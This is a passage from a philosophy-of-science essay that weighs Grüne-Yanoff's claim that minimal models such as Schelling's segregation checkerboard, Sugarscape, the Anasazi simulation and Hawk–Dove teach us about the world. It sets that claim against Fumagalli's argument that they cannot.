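Grüne-Yanoff writes that before Schelling it was "widely believed that racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregation", but cites nobody who believed it. Fumagalli doubts that many people did. He objects that other causes of segregation were already known and that Schelling himself named some of them.

Schelling's own papers support this. Both begin by listing ways in which people become separated, and the choices he models are only one of them. The 1971 paper singles out two others as main causes. One is organised action, legal or illegal, to keep a group out. The other is economic, since the poor live apart from the rich and colour is correlated with income. Schelling concluded that even if people chose their homes without regard to colour and nobody organised to exclude anyone, black and white Americans would not be randomly distributed.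 He referred readers to a 1967 work by Pascal for a comprehensive treatment, so economists were already studying the economic cause. He also thought that, on grounds of civil rights and social equity, his subject might belong "in third place".

However, not all of these causes count against the hypothesis. When white homeowners agree not to sell to black buyers, the exclusion is organised, but racist preferences are usually behind it. Someone could have known all about such agreements and still thought that racism was necessary for segregation. Congress had banned discrimination in most housing in 1968, and a supporter of that law could easily have thought so too.

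The economic cause is an exception, because sorting by income requires no hostility from anyone choosing a home. A defender could reply that racism caused the income gap, but then the hypothesis is about a society's history, not its residents' preferences. Schelling also mentions separation through channels of communication. If people advertise rooms on church bulletin boards and the churches are already separate, black tenants will rent from black landlords and white tenants from white ones. Nobody who accepted either account could consistently believe that all segregation requires racist preferences.

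Schelling presented his target differently, asking how far one can infer people's preferences, and how strong they are, from the segregation one observes. He wrote that one might be tempted to suppose that an unseen hand separates people in a way that reflects some collective preference or popular will. In 1969 he conjectured that the collective results of unorganised segregation "bear no close relation to individual intent".

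This suggests the narrower hypothesis that, when nobody organises segregation and incomes do not explain it, a city becomes highly segregated only if its residents want it to be. The hypothesis allows for the other causes on Schelling's list, so they do not count against it. The checkerboard does contradict it, provided the board describes a relevant possibility. Many people could have held this belief without stating it, because it is natural to assume that a strong pattern has a strong motive behind it.

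But this evidence shows only that people could have held the belief. Schelling describes it as tempting and does not name anyone who held it. His papers show what one economist took for granted in 1969 and 1971, and he may have known more about segregation than most of his readers. The historical claim that Grüne-Yanoff needs is therefore plausible for the narrower hypothesis and doubtful for the one he states.

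His philosophical claim is easier to defend. He says that anyone who had high confidence in the hypothesis learned from the model, and this can be true even if there were few such people. But if hardly anyone held the belief, the checkerboard is a weaker example, because refuting that belief can't explain why the model became so famous. Some other benefit must then account for much of its influence.

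### What if the belief was only "usually" or "mainly"?

Perhaps most people believed something more moderate, such as that racist preferences are usually present in segregated cities or are the main cause of segregation. The checkerboard doesn't contradict either claim, because both are about actual cities.

A model may still weaken a moderate belief indirectly, by removing a reason for it. Suppose an official thinks that a city's residents have either a strong wish to live apart or a mild wish not to be in the minority, and considers the two equally likely before looking at the city. The official also thinks that the strong wish would produce high segregation with probability 0.9, and that the mild wish could never do so. On seeing that the city is highly segregated, the official will be certain that its residents have the strong wish.

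Then the official learns about Schelling's model and accepts that the mild wish could produce the same pattern. How much confidence remains in the strong wish depends on how likely the official now thinks this is:

- If the probability is 0.01, confidence in the strong wish is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.99.
- If it is 0.6, confidence falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a bare possibility justifies raising the probability from zero to something above zero. This removes the official's certainty but may leave the belief almost as strong as before. To get to 0.6, the official needs a reason to think that mild preferences would *often* segregate a real city. The tokens nearly always separate on the board, but this is such a reason only if real residents behave sufficiently like tokens, and a minimal model lacks that kind of link.

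So if people believed only that racism was the main cause, the checkerboard gave them little reason to change their minds.

### Do mild preferences segregate real cities?

Researchers have mostly tested the model with fixed boundaries, which predicts that once the share of a minority in a neighbourhood passes a threshold, or tipping point, the majority leaves. In 2009 the economist William Easterly tested this prediction on census data for neighbourhoods in American metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000, and found that it largely failed. Neighbourhoods that started out very white lost more white residents than more mixed ones did. If tipping were the main process, the mixed neighbourhoods should have lost them faster.

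Other economists view the checkerboard more favourably. VoxEU's *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* says it still guides empirical research, and cites work by Card and colleagues (2008) and Bayer and colleagues (2014). Card and colleagues, who also used census data for 1970 to 2000, did find signs of tipping in most cities, typically when minorities made up 5 to 20 per cent of a neighbourhood.

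Those thresholds are far below the one half that Schelling's tokens accept, but white residents' preferences may still have been mild. In Schelling's account of tipping, the least tolerant residents leave first. Their departure raises the minority's share, which may drive out people who would have been happy with the original mix. A neighbourhood can therefore tip at 10 per cent even if most of its residents would have accepted much more. Census counts of who moved cannot show whether most residents were intolerant or only the first to leave were, so neither study settles how mild the preferences were.

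*The Schelling Model* (2012, last updated 2025), an online notebook entry, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation in America. Schelling did not go that far, though he would have agreed that individual choice was only one of the causes. He also thought that the causes reinforce one another. Differences in income might separate two groups just enough to make people conscious of colour, and their choices could then complete the separation. In that case, removing the income differences later might not bring the groups back together.

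Zhang's *Tipping and Residential Segregation* gives a reason to expect this kind of persistence. In Zhang's version of the checkerboard, every agent prefers a mixed neighbourhood, but a completely segregated board is less likely to tip into another pattern than a mixed board is, so the board is segregated almost all the time. If real cities work similarly, mild preferences could keep a city segregated long after the laws and agreements that first divided it have ended.

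## What other beliefs can such models change?

In his 2013 paper, Grüne-Yanoff argues that models without an established link to a target can do more than refute beliefs about what is impossible. They can also point to possible mechanisms, show that a process cannot produce a certain result, and supply potential explanations. Most of his new examples still refute a belief that something cannot happen. He uses a few to raise confidence in a hypothesis instead, which requires more than a single possible case.

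### How-possibly explanations

A how-possibly explanation describes what could produce a phenomenon, whereas a how-actually explanation identifies what did. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, notes that philosophers agree surprisingly little about this distinction. Grüne-Yanoff doesn't try to settle their debate, but he uses it to separate five kinds of learning.

The philosopher William Dray started the debate over how-possibly explanations in 1957. He thought they answer someone who believes an event could not have happened. Suppose a cat is sitting on a roof that no cat could jump onto. A ladder against the wall shows how the cat could have got there, even if nobody knows whether it climbed the ladder. Dray held that such an explanation gives a necessary condition for the event. Richard Reiner objected in 1993 that it doesn't. The ladder wasn't necessary, for example,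 because the cat could also have climbed a tree. It is only a necessary part of one set of conditions that together would have been enough for the cat to reach the roof.

David Resnik (1991) treated how-possibly explanations as unfinished how-actually explanations. In his view, a how-possibly explanation gives a reasonably complete account of how the phenomenon came about, but lacks good evidence that the conditions and the process were real. Patrick Forber (2010) distinguished local how-possibly explanations, which start from the actual conditions of a real object, from global ones, which concern an idealised object in merely possible conditions.

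In the 2012 preprint, Grüne-Yanoff sorted models by whether their starting conditions and their process are each actual or merely possible, and by whether their result is concrete or abstract. A concrete result is something observed in the world, such as the history of one settlement, while an abstract result is a pattern that the modeller ties to no particular case. This gives eight combinations. He excluded the two in which both the conditions and the process are actual, because he regarded those models as representational. In the published paper, he dropped one of the remaining six types and named the other five after what people can learn from them.

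| Model | Starting conditions | Process | Result | Kind of learning (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | One actual, the rest possible | Possible | Abstract | Something believed impossible can happen |
| Self-control | Possible | Possible | Concrete | What mechanism could be at work |
| Anasazi settlement | Actual | Possible | Concrete | A process cannot produce a result |
| Preferences for reciprocity | Possible | Actual in the preprint, possible in 2013 | Abstract | What a possible system can do |
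| Cleaner fish | Possible | Actual | Concrete | A potential explanation |
| Sugarscape | Possible | Possible | Abstract | Not in the 2013 paper |

Grüne-Yanoff connects the checkerboard model with the work of Dray and Reiner, the cleaner fish model with that of Resnik, the Anasazi settlement model with what Forber calls local explanations, and the reciprocity model with what Forber calls global ones. The self-control model belongs with explanations that describe a process by which conditions lead to a result that seems incompatible with them.

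### Waves of migration on a grid of sugar

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, a set of computer simulations, in 1996. As Grüne-Yanoff describes it in the preprint, the agents live on a 51-by-51 grid whose squares hold different amounts of sugar. In every round, each agent looks for the closest square with sugar, moves there and eats. Harvested squares regain one unit of sugar per round, and agents die if they have less sugar than they need. To study migration, Epstein and Axtell put all the agents in a block in the south-west corner and let them see up to ten squares away.

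The agents moved north-east in waves. One group set off, and the next followed only when the first had gone a long way. Epstein and Axtell attributed the waves to the agents' search for food and the slow regrowth of sugar. The direction was also surprising, because a single agent cannot move diagonally.

Grüne-Yanoff says that the model should lower confidence in the hypotheses that waves of migration cannot arise from the search for food alone and that they cannot go in directions in which single agents cannot move. He suggests that Epstein and Axtell themselves had believed this, since they wrote that the model produced "a phenomenon we did not expect". But people can fail to expect something without believing it impossible. The hypothesis about direction is also hard to take seriously as a general belief, because a rook in chess cannot move diagonally but can get from one corner of the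 board to the opposite one in two moves.

Of these examples, Sugarscape best fits the definition of a minimal model. In an earlier paper, *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, Grüne-Yanoff says that Sugarscape's patterns resemble real migrations and markets only if we ignore many features of the real ones. But it is also the example for which it is hardest to find a belief about the world that anyone had to give up.

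### Can natural selection favour returning a favour?

The economist Werner Güth's 1995 model concerns preferences, such as a wish to return favours. It starts with a population whose members want different things and choose rationally, given what they want. Some choices lead to more offspring than others, and offspring inherit their parents' preferences, so preferences that lead to successful choices spread.

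An invented example shows how this could favour reciprocity. One person can entrust money to another, who then either shares the gains or keeps everything. Without trust, each gets 1. If the second person shares, each gets 2. If the second person keeps everything, they get 3 and the first person gets nothing. People who can recognise a selfish partner will not trust them, so the selfish partner gets 1, while a partner who likes to return favours gets 2. If larger gains mean more offspring, the preference for returning favours spreads. But if people trust everyone because they cannot tell the two types apart, selfish partners get 3 and the preference dies out.

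According to Grüne-Yanoff, anyone who was confident that reciprocity, fairness or trust could not be an adaptive trait has good reason to change their mind. This is a more serious belief than those he draws from Sugarscape, but by 1995 it was no longer easy to hold about reciprocity, because the cleaner-fish model, also on his list, had offered an evolutionary explanation of reciprocal behaviour 24 years earlier. Güth's model adds the possibility that selection favours the underlying preference as well as the behaviour.

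The preprint and the published paper differ on whether this model has a link to the world. The preprint counts the model's process as actual because natural selection is real. The published paper counts it as merely possible because Güth adapted it from the selection of much simpler traits. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the second is more detailed. Natural selection happens, but it may not select preferences through the rational choices they lead to. Whether a process counts as actual therefore depends partly on how we describe it, so the line between minimal and representational models is less clear than the table suggests.

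### Self-control in people who discount the future steeply

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, tries to explain how people resist temptation without assuming a separate faculty of will. His starting point is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls in inverse proportion to its delay:

value now = value at no delay / (constant + impatience × delay)

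Suppose the constant and the impatience factor are both 1, and delay is measured in weeks. Someone will be able to choose either 50 dollars or 90 dollars a week later. Four weeks before the smaller reward is available, it is worth 50/5 = 10 to them and the larger one is worth 90/6 = 15, so they plan to wait. But once they can have the 50 dollars immediately, it is worth 50 and the 90 dollars are worth 90/2 = 45, so they take the smaller reward. If rewards lost a fixed percentage of their value for each week of delay, this reversal would never happen.

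But people are only moderately impulsive. Most addicts, for example, eventually overcome their addiction. Many researchers therefore doubted that people discount hyperbolically.

Ainslie's answer is that people treat their present choice as a prediction of their later ones. A dieter who eats one piece of chocolate does not gain a noticeable amount of weight, but loses the expectation of sticking to the diet. Suppose the person above faces the same choice every week for five weeks and thinks that whatever they do today they will do every time. They are then comparing two series of rewards:

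- Five smaller rewards: 50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 114.
- Five larger rewards: 90 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) ≈ 131.

So they wait, although they discount the future exactly as before.

Grüne-Yanoff thinks that this model can change two beliefs. It refutes the belief that moderate impulsiveness is incompatible with hyperbolic discounting, since nothing we know rules out self-prediction. This is the same kind of argument as for the checkerboard. The model also supports a stronger conclusion, that if people do discount hyperbolically, we should become more confident that self-prediction restrains them, since something must and few other processes seem able to.

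That conclusion depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for alternatives. Ainslie discusses several, including restricted bank accounts, pressure from other people and diverting one's attention, and argues that each is too limited, but there may be others that nobody has thought of. His case that self-prediction is necessary for willpower also relies on thought experiments about choice, which add support that the model does not provide. He defends this method in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007), arguing that controlled experiments fail to capture mental processes that feed back on themselves.

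Much of the model has experimental support, however. Grüne-Yanoff says that Ainslie can treat hyperbolic discounting only as a possibility, given what he is trying to show, but Ainslie calls it a finding that has stood up to repeated testing. Evidence also suggests that considering several choices together makes people more patient. In one experiment, students chose between a smaller amount of money or pizza immediately and a larger amount a week later. Those who made a new choice each week for five weeks took the smaller amount much more often than those who had to decide for all five weeks at the start. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water showed the same pattern.

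Ainslie thinks experiments cannot test whether merely seeing today's choice as a test case has this effect. He does have some indirect evidence, since students became moderately more patient when experimenters suggested to them that each choice predicted their later ones. The model thus combines several tested parts with one that is merely plausible, so it is a minimal model only if one such part is enough to make it minimal.

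### Why hosts do not eat their cleaners

The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* feeds on the parasites of larger fish, which could eat it but don't. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that this is because they meet repeatedly, so a host that eats its cleaner gains a meal but loses that cleaner's future help. He treated the relationship as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains from cheating in a single round but both do better over time if they cooperate. The process is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is.

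A calculation with invented numbers shows what the explanation requires. Suppose a cleaner is worth as much as three cleanings when eaten, and a host that eats its cleaner cannot find another. If the host and the cleaner meet again with probability *w* after each cleaning, a host that always spares its cleaner can expect this many further cleanings:

*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*)

If *w* is 0.9, the host can expect nine cleanings and does better by sparing the cleaner. If *w* is 0.5, the host can expect only one and does better by eating the cleaner.

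Trivers listed conditions that would make restraint worthwhile. Hosts must suffer from parasites, and finding a new cleaner must be difficult or dangerous. A host that spares its cleaner must be able to find it again, and cleaners must live long enough for this to matter. Grüne-Yanoff says that many people before 1971 probably believed that no such evolutionary explanation was possible, and that the model gave them good reason to change their minds. As with the checkerboard, he doesn't name anyone who held the belief.

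He also says the model gave people grounds for accepting Trivers's list as the necessary conditions for an explanation of this kind. Reiner's objection to Dray applies here too. The model can show that the conditions would together be enough, but hosts might also spare their cleaners for some other reason, for instance because cleaners taste bad. Grüne-Yanoff adds that marine biologists learned from the model what to look for. This was no doubt useful, but by his own definition, people do not learn from a model if it merely suggests a hypothesis for them to test.

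The cleaner-fish model is about a real species, and the process it relies on occurs in many other cases. In 1971, only the model's conditions lacked an established link to the target, and biologists could check them. One condition, for example, is that "individual hosts do, in fact, reuse the same cleaner". The model was therefore minimal only because nobody had yet established that link, and it stopped being minimal once somebody did.

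### What the Anasazi simulation failed to reproduce

In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (2002), Axtell, Epstein and colleagues simulated the history of Long House Valley in Arizona. Ancestral Pueblo farmers, often called the Anasazi, abandoned the valley soon after 1300. (Grüne-Yanoff dates the exodus to around 1400.) The researchers used tree rings, pollen, sediments and other evidence to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year.

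They then placed simulated households of five on this landscape. Each person needs 160 kilograms of maize a year, and a household can store up to two years' supply. When a household's stores and expected harvest won't feed it for the coming year, it moves to the closest free land that can. If there is none, it leaves the valley. Daughters form new households when they marry.

The researchers adjusted eight parameters, such as the average harvest and the ages at which households stop growing or die out, to match the number of households in the archaeological record. The best runs follow the rise and fall of the population closely, although the peak just after 1100 is somewhat too high. But the simulated valley never empties, whereas the real inhabitants all left. According to the model, the valley could still have supported a smaller population after 1300, mainly in the north.

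Grüne-Yanoff argues that people can learn from this failure. It should lower their confidence that decisions about food and harvests were enough to cause the exodus, and raise their confidence that something else, such as the attraction of another community, played a part. In his other examples, a model shows that something is possible, but here it is supposed to support the belief that something is impossible.

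This is much harder, since a failed attempt does not rule out success with different assumptions. Grüne-Yanoff writes that the exodus cannot be produced with "any available push-type process", meaning a process where the environment directly drives people's decisions. But Axtell and colleagues adjusted only numbers in their search, and households chose land by the same rule throughout.

Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, later used an automated search to test many other rules. They combined nine factors, including the quality of the land and the presence of other households, with four assumptions about where households get their information. Rules that favoured good land near other people or in a different zone matched the record better than choosing the closest plot. The result shows that the original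 team had left many plausible rules untested. Because some of the factors are social, it does not show that decisions about food alone could have emptied the valley.

Grüne-Yanoff himself made a similar point in his earlier paper. He argued that the simulation did not explain the valley's history, because indefinitely many other rules would reproduce that history about as well. But if so many rules are untested, one of them might also have emptied the valley.

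How much we can learn from the failure depends on how likely the search was to find a suitable rule if there was one. Suppose somebody is 0.5 confident that a rule based on food could empty the valley:

- If the search had a 0.9 chance of finding such a rule, its failure lowers their confidence to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09.
- If the chance was only 0.2, their confidence falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44.

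Even if food shortages alone were not a sufficient cause, the missing cause may not have been cultural attraction. Axtell and colleagues suggest that malnutrition and epidemic disease together may have killed more people than their model indicates. Or the population may have become too small to maintain its institutions, so the remaining people decided to leave.

The Anasazi simulation is also a weak example of a minimal model, because most of it is based on evidence about the target. The landscape comes from the valley's own soil and weather, and the households' needs come from studies of Pueblo groups and other subsistence farmers. The decision rules have much less support, because no records of how these people made decisions survive, and Grüne-Yanoff points out that small-scale farming societies today differ widely in how much they share and cooperate. A good match with the population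 record does little to confirm the rules either. In the doctoral thesis *Simulating prehistoric population dynamics and adaptive behavioral responses to the environment*, more realistic births and deaths produced population patterns that differed from the record.

The rules also contribute little to the result. Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the simulation and found that its success depended on two parameters that adjust how many people the valley could feed. The households' decisions improved the match only modestly compared with assuming that the population was always as large as the land allowed. What we can learn about the exodus therefore depends mainly on whether the maize estimates are right. If they are too high for the years after 1300, the last families may have run out of food, and we could learn nothing about why they left from the simulation's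 failure to empty the valley.

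## Why does Fumagalli deny that minimal models teach anything about the world?

Roberto Fumagalli argues that a minimal model contains no information about any real system. If people change their minds about the world after studying one, the justification must come from what they already know about it. He made this case briefly in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) and at greater length in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*. His argument succeeds against the claim that a model can justify such a change by itself. It is less successful against Grüne-Yanoff's 2013 claim that people learn from a model together with their background beliefs.

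### The thesis he attacks

Fumagalli uses "LMM" for the thesis that considering minimal models by themselves can justify changing one's confidence in hypotheses about what is necessary or impossible in real targets. He takes "minimal" in the strict sense, so these models have no relation linking them to the world.

Fumagalli's critique applies mainly to Grüne-Yanoff's 2009 paper, so he has fewer opponents than the titles of the papers suggest. Casini argues that a model can lack certain links to the world and still help to explain real economic events. Yasha Rohwer and Collin Rice (2013) defend learning from a model of fighting animals, and Batterman and Rice defend the physicists' kind of minimal model. But all of them allow that some world-linking relation may hold between model and target, and *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* accepts that its critique therefore does not directly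 apply to them.

Fumagalli does not object to simplification as such. Engineers who ignore air resistance, or economists who leave out taxes, may have good reason to think the omission makes little difference. He asks what a model can teach us about the world when no one can appeal to such a reason.

### Which feature of the model does the teaching?

According to *No Learning from Minimal Models*, influential defenders of minimal models fail to explain which of the models' properties enable people to learn from them. People can learn from the model aeroplane in the wind tunnel because it has the same shape as the real plane, and shape affects how air flows. Fumagalli wants defenders to identify such a property in any given case, but it need not be the same for every minimal model, since different properties might matter in different contexts.

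The definition of a minimal model rules out two of Grüne-Yanoff's three grounds for treating a scenario as a relevant possibility, leaving only credibility. If credibility means only that the assumptions fit together, a well-constructed ghost story is credible too, yet no one concludes from it that ghosts could exist. If credibility also requires the assumptions to fit what we know about real causes, as Sugden holds, then the model seems to have a connection to the world after all.

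A defender can answer part of this. Unlike most stories, Akerlof's model of used cars contains a valid derivation, so we can learn from it what follows from its assumptions, even if the model doesn't resemble the world. But Fumagalli's complaint still applies to *S*, the claim that the assumptions describe a real possibility, because nothing in the derivation supports it.

### The dilemma

*No Learning from Minimal Models* concludes that minimal models cannot prompt learning about real targets unless people supplement them with further information or presuppositions about those targets. This is a problem for defenders of minimal models, because any learning then seems to be due to the added information rather than to the model.

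Schelling's checkerboard illustrates both halves of Fumagalli's argument. Without the words "neighbour" and "preference", the model is a rule for rearranging plus signs and zeros that usually sorts them into clusters. That result would hold however people chose where to live. The same rule could describe guests changing seats at a dinner or two kinds of bacteria on a dish. A city planner who knew only the rule and its outcome would have no reason to change any belief about housing.

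To reach a conclusion about housing, the planner has to add that households notice who lives near them, that they can move, and that some might leave if they were outnumbered. These are beliefs about real people. On Fumagalli's view, it is they that justify giving up the hypothesis that segregation requires racist preferences. (He also doubts that many people held this hypothesis, but the dilemma does not depend on that.)

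The first half of the dilemma is persuasive. Even Grüne-Yanoff's "conceptual link" makes a rule for moving tokens a rule about migration only if someone interprets the tokens as people. The second half is more doubtful. The planner in 1968 probably already knew that households notice their neighbours and sometimes move, but still had not concluded that mild preferences could divide a city.

### Hawks and Doves

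Fumagalli's other main example comes from biology. Animals of the same species often settle contests over food, territory or mates by display and retreat, even when they have weapons that could kill. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price observed that biologists often explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price used game theory to argue that it can also benefit the individual. Grüne-Yanoff traces how biologists adopted game theory and economists later adopted the biologists' version in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* (2011).

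The basic Hawk–Dove model has two types of animal, which meet at random in pairs and compete for something worth *V*. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A Dove displays, but retreats if the other animal attacks. An injury reduces an animal's payoff by *C*. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win. When two Doves meet, they share the prize or each is equally likely to get it. Each entry below is the expected payoff to the animal on the left, measured by the effect on its number of offspring.

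| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| Dove | 0 | *V*/2 |

Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10. In a population of Doves, a Dove gains 2 points per contest on average, but a single Hawk would gain 4 every time, so Hawks have more offspring and spread. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk loses 3 points per contest on average, while a single Dove gets 0 and so does better. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once almost everyone follows it. Neither strategy is stable here. A textbook exercise, *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Group versus Individual Selection* (2020), has students use a spreadsheet to test whether Doves can invade a population of Hawks, and tells them that the answer may be surprising.

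The population settles where both types do equally well. If *p* is the share of Hawks, the condition is:

*p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* = (1 − *p*)*V*/2

This gives *p* = *V*/*C*, or 0.4 in the example. If half the population were Hawks, Hawks would average 0.5 per contest and Doves 1, so the share of Hawks would fall. If 30 per cent were Hawks, Hawks would average 1.9 and Doves 1.4, so their share would rise. At 40 per cent, two Hawks meet in 16 per cent of contests, and the other 84 per cent end without injury.

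No animal in this model holds back for the good of the species, though the species would do better if they all did. The average animal gets 1.2 per contest at equilibrium, but would get 2 in a population of Doves. The model therefore contradicts the necessity hypothesis that restraint in fights evolves only if selection favours what is good for the group.

But the payoff table contains nothing about animals, and Fumagalli's dilemma applies to it as much as to the checkerboard. Game theorists use the same table for the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. To draw conclusions about stags from the table, a biologist has to add that offspring inherit their parents' way of fighting and that injuries reduce the number of offspring. The result also depends on the numbers. If an injury subtracted 2 from a Hawk's payoff instead of 10,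 a Hawk would average 1 against another Hawk, more than the 0 a Dove gets against a Hawk. Hawks would then take over, and every contest would be a fight.

The model cannot supply these numbers. As Király, Varga and colleagues note in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, classical models of this type are used to find the endpoint of evolution for a fixed set of possible outcomes. Even with the right numbers, the endpoint may depend on further facts. If the contestants come from two separate populations, one population may end up all Hawks and the other all Doves. Earlier studies predicted this split from any starting point, but Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) show in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that both populations can settle on the same mixture of Hawks and Doves if their members occasionally revise what they do after observing a few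 past contests.

Predicting how often stags fight takes a good deal of information about stags, but refuting the necessity hypothesis takes much less. A biologist has to believe only that animals could inherit different ways of fighting and that an injury could harm an animal more than winning would benefit it. Hardly anyone doubts this, since a broken leg can easily do an animal more harm than one meal does it good. Because these beliefs are about animals, Fumagalli can call them information about the target. But biologists can hold them without comparing the model with a real species, and biologists who knew that fights can be fatal had still explained restraint by the good of the species.

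The example is a limited defence of minimal models. Restraint being often explained by species benefit is a weaker claim than restraint being impossible without it. A biologist who thought only that species benefit was the usual cause of restraint could still think so after seeing the model. It is also uncertain how much the simple model contributed. Maynard Smith and Price explored more complicated versions, in which animals can follow several strategies and respond to what their opponents do. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* uses the basic version because it is a more plausible candidate for a minimal model. That is a fair way to test LMM, but the more complicated versions could also have persuaded biologists in 1973.

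### Is the weaker thesis trivial?

A defender who accepts the first half of the dilemma may retreat to a weaker thesis, which Fumagalli calls LMM*. It says, roughly, that people can learn about a target from a minimal model if they also have information about the target. In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli names no one who has explicitly given up LMM for LMM*, but he thinks parts of Grüne-Yanoff's work could be read that way. He regards this kind of retreat as trivial.

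An extreme case shows why. Suppose the information added to the checkerboard is that a real city became segregated although none of its residents had racist preferences. Then that city refutes the hypothesis, and the checkerboard contributes nothing. If LMM* covers cases like this, nobody has reason to dispute it.

Grüne-Yanoff had already described the added information more narrowly in his 2013 paper. He writes that we learn from a model "in conjunction with background knowledge and beliefs", and that this knowledge consists at least partly of claims about possible states that are not actual. On this description, the planner adds only that people *could* leave when outnumbered, without adding that any city works like the board.

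This suggests a thesis stronger than LMM* and weaker than LMM:

> People can justifiably change their confidence in an impossibility hypothesis about the world by combining a minimal model with beliefs about what is possible, without assuming that the model resembles a target.

It is not trivial, because anyone who accepts the representational view has to reject it.

Fumagalli's dilemma does not clearly rule this thesis out. The 2009 definition lists relations that a minimal model lacks, but it does not require the model's scenario to be impossible. A scenario could therefore be possible without having any of those relations. Fumagalli could reply that claiming a scenario could exist already ties the model to the world. But then no model that presents a relevant possibility would be minimal, and Grüne-Yanoff's own examples would fall outside his definition.

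When people learn something by combining a model with what they already know, it is also debatable whether they learned it from the model. Suppose a shopper has read the price of everything in the basket and expects to pay less than £50, but then adds up the prices and gets £53. Someone could insist that the shopper learned everything from the price labels, since the addition contains no information about groceries. Yet the shopper was still wrong about the bill after reading every label, and needed the addition to justify a change of mind.

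Grüne-Yanoff's minimal models work like the addition. Fumagalli can fairly point out that a perfect reasoner would reach the same conclusion from the background beliefs alone. But human beings learn more from a model when its result is harder to foresee. The Hawk–Dove equilibrium follows from the payoffs in a line of algebra. The checkerboard result is harder to predict, because few people would guess that agents who like an even mix best can end up completely segregated, as Pancs and Vriend found.

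Needing outside information does not by itself distinguish minimal models from other models, either. Testing a scale model in a wind tunnel teaches engineers about the plane only if they also believe that the scale model has the right proportions, yet no one concludes that they learn nothing from the test. Fumagalli can answer that the engineers add a belief about how the scale model relates to the plane. If that belief is true, the scale model carries information about the plane, whereas a minimal model has no such relation to the world.

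So the defender needs a reason for believing *S* that does not depend on likeness, and such reasons are not easy to find. Schelling's evidence gives the planner a reason to think that people could follow the checkerboard's rule, since people in restaurants, clubs and classrooms do something similar. But that is a likeness between one part of the model and real behaviour, and strictly speaking, a model supported in this way isn't minimal. Much of our knowledge of unbuilt or unseen things also rests on the likeness of parts. An engineer may know that a bridge of a completely new design could stand, even though the whole bridge resembles nothing that exists, because its steel cables and concrete towers behave in known ways.

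Sometimes, however, a possibility hardly needs support. Fumagalli extends his argument to other examples, including a model by the economist James Tobin. Changes in the money supply tend to come before changes in national income, and some economists had treated this timing as evidence that money drives the economy. In 1970, Tobin constructed a model in which the central bank merely supplies the money that businesses want, so money does not drive the economy, yet changes in money still come first. Tobin did not believe that the economy worked like this, but a coherent counterexample was enough to show that anyone who thought the timing alone *proved* the influence of money had made a mistake in reasoning.

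If the timing was such a person's reason for believing that money drives income, they have to lower their confidence in that belief. A critic might say they have learned about logic and not about the economy, but this looks like learning in Grüne-Yanoff's sense, and it requires very little information about real economies. However, few people rely on timing alone. An economist who treats it as one piece of evidence among many will want to know how likely Tobin's arrangement is in practice, and they can't judge that from its coherence.

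### Possible explanations, clusters of models and new ideas

Defenders might argue that minimal models teach us something less directly. Fumagalli considers several such arguments, and his demand for information about the target applies to each.

One defence of minimal models is that they can provide how-possibly explanations, which describe a possible cause of a phenomenon even if it is not the real one. *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* uses "how-possibly explanation" more broadly than Dray did, for any attempt to identify possible causes, whether or not people previously thought the phenomenon impossible. On this usage, a how-possibly explanation may leave everyone's confidence unchanged. If biologists already knew of three ways in which restraint could evolve, learning of a fourth would not refute anything they believed.

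It is also easy to invent a possible cause unless something limits what counts as possible. A model in which an invisible referee stops every fight before anyone is hurt would produce restraint without group selection, just as the Hawk–Dove model does. Biologists take Hawk–Dove seriously and ignore the referee because they know that animals inherit behaviour and that wounds reduce an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. This supports Fumagalli, since it takes information about real animals to tell a serious explanation from a silly one. The defender's best answer is again that biologists had this information before 1973 but needed the model to see what followed from it.

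Another defence is that scientists rarely rely on a single model. In Fumagalli's usage, models come in clusters when scientists can best predict or explain something by combining several models with different structures. For example, a field biologist might use one model, based on observations, to estimate how much injuries harm stags, and then use the Hawk–Dove model to work out whether stags would benefit from restraint. By Fumagalli's standard, the information about stags comes entirely from the first model. That is true, but the biologist could conclude nothing about restraint without the second. The case therefore supports LMM* but neither supports nor weakens LMM.

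Clusters can help in a different way, which does not require any of the models to represent a target. An impossibility hypothesis is false if *any* of several models that contradict it describes a real possibility. Suppose somebody gives each of three such models a probability of 0.3 of doing so. If these probabilities are independent, the probability that at least one of the models succeeds is:

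1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Confidence in the impossibility hypothesis can then be at most about 0.34, compared with 0.7 for one model alone. If all three models share a doubtful assumption, the gain may disappear, because they will tend to fail together. Models with different structures are less likely to have this problem, so Fumagalli's kind of cluster is more useful here. But the person still needs a reason for giving each model a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.01. Three models at 0.01 each would lower the maximum confidence only to about 0.97.

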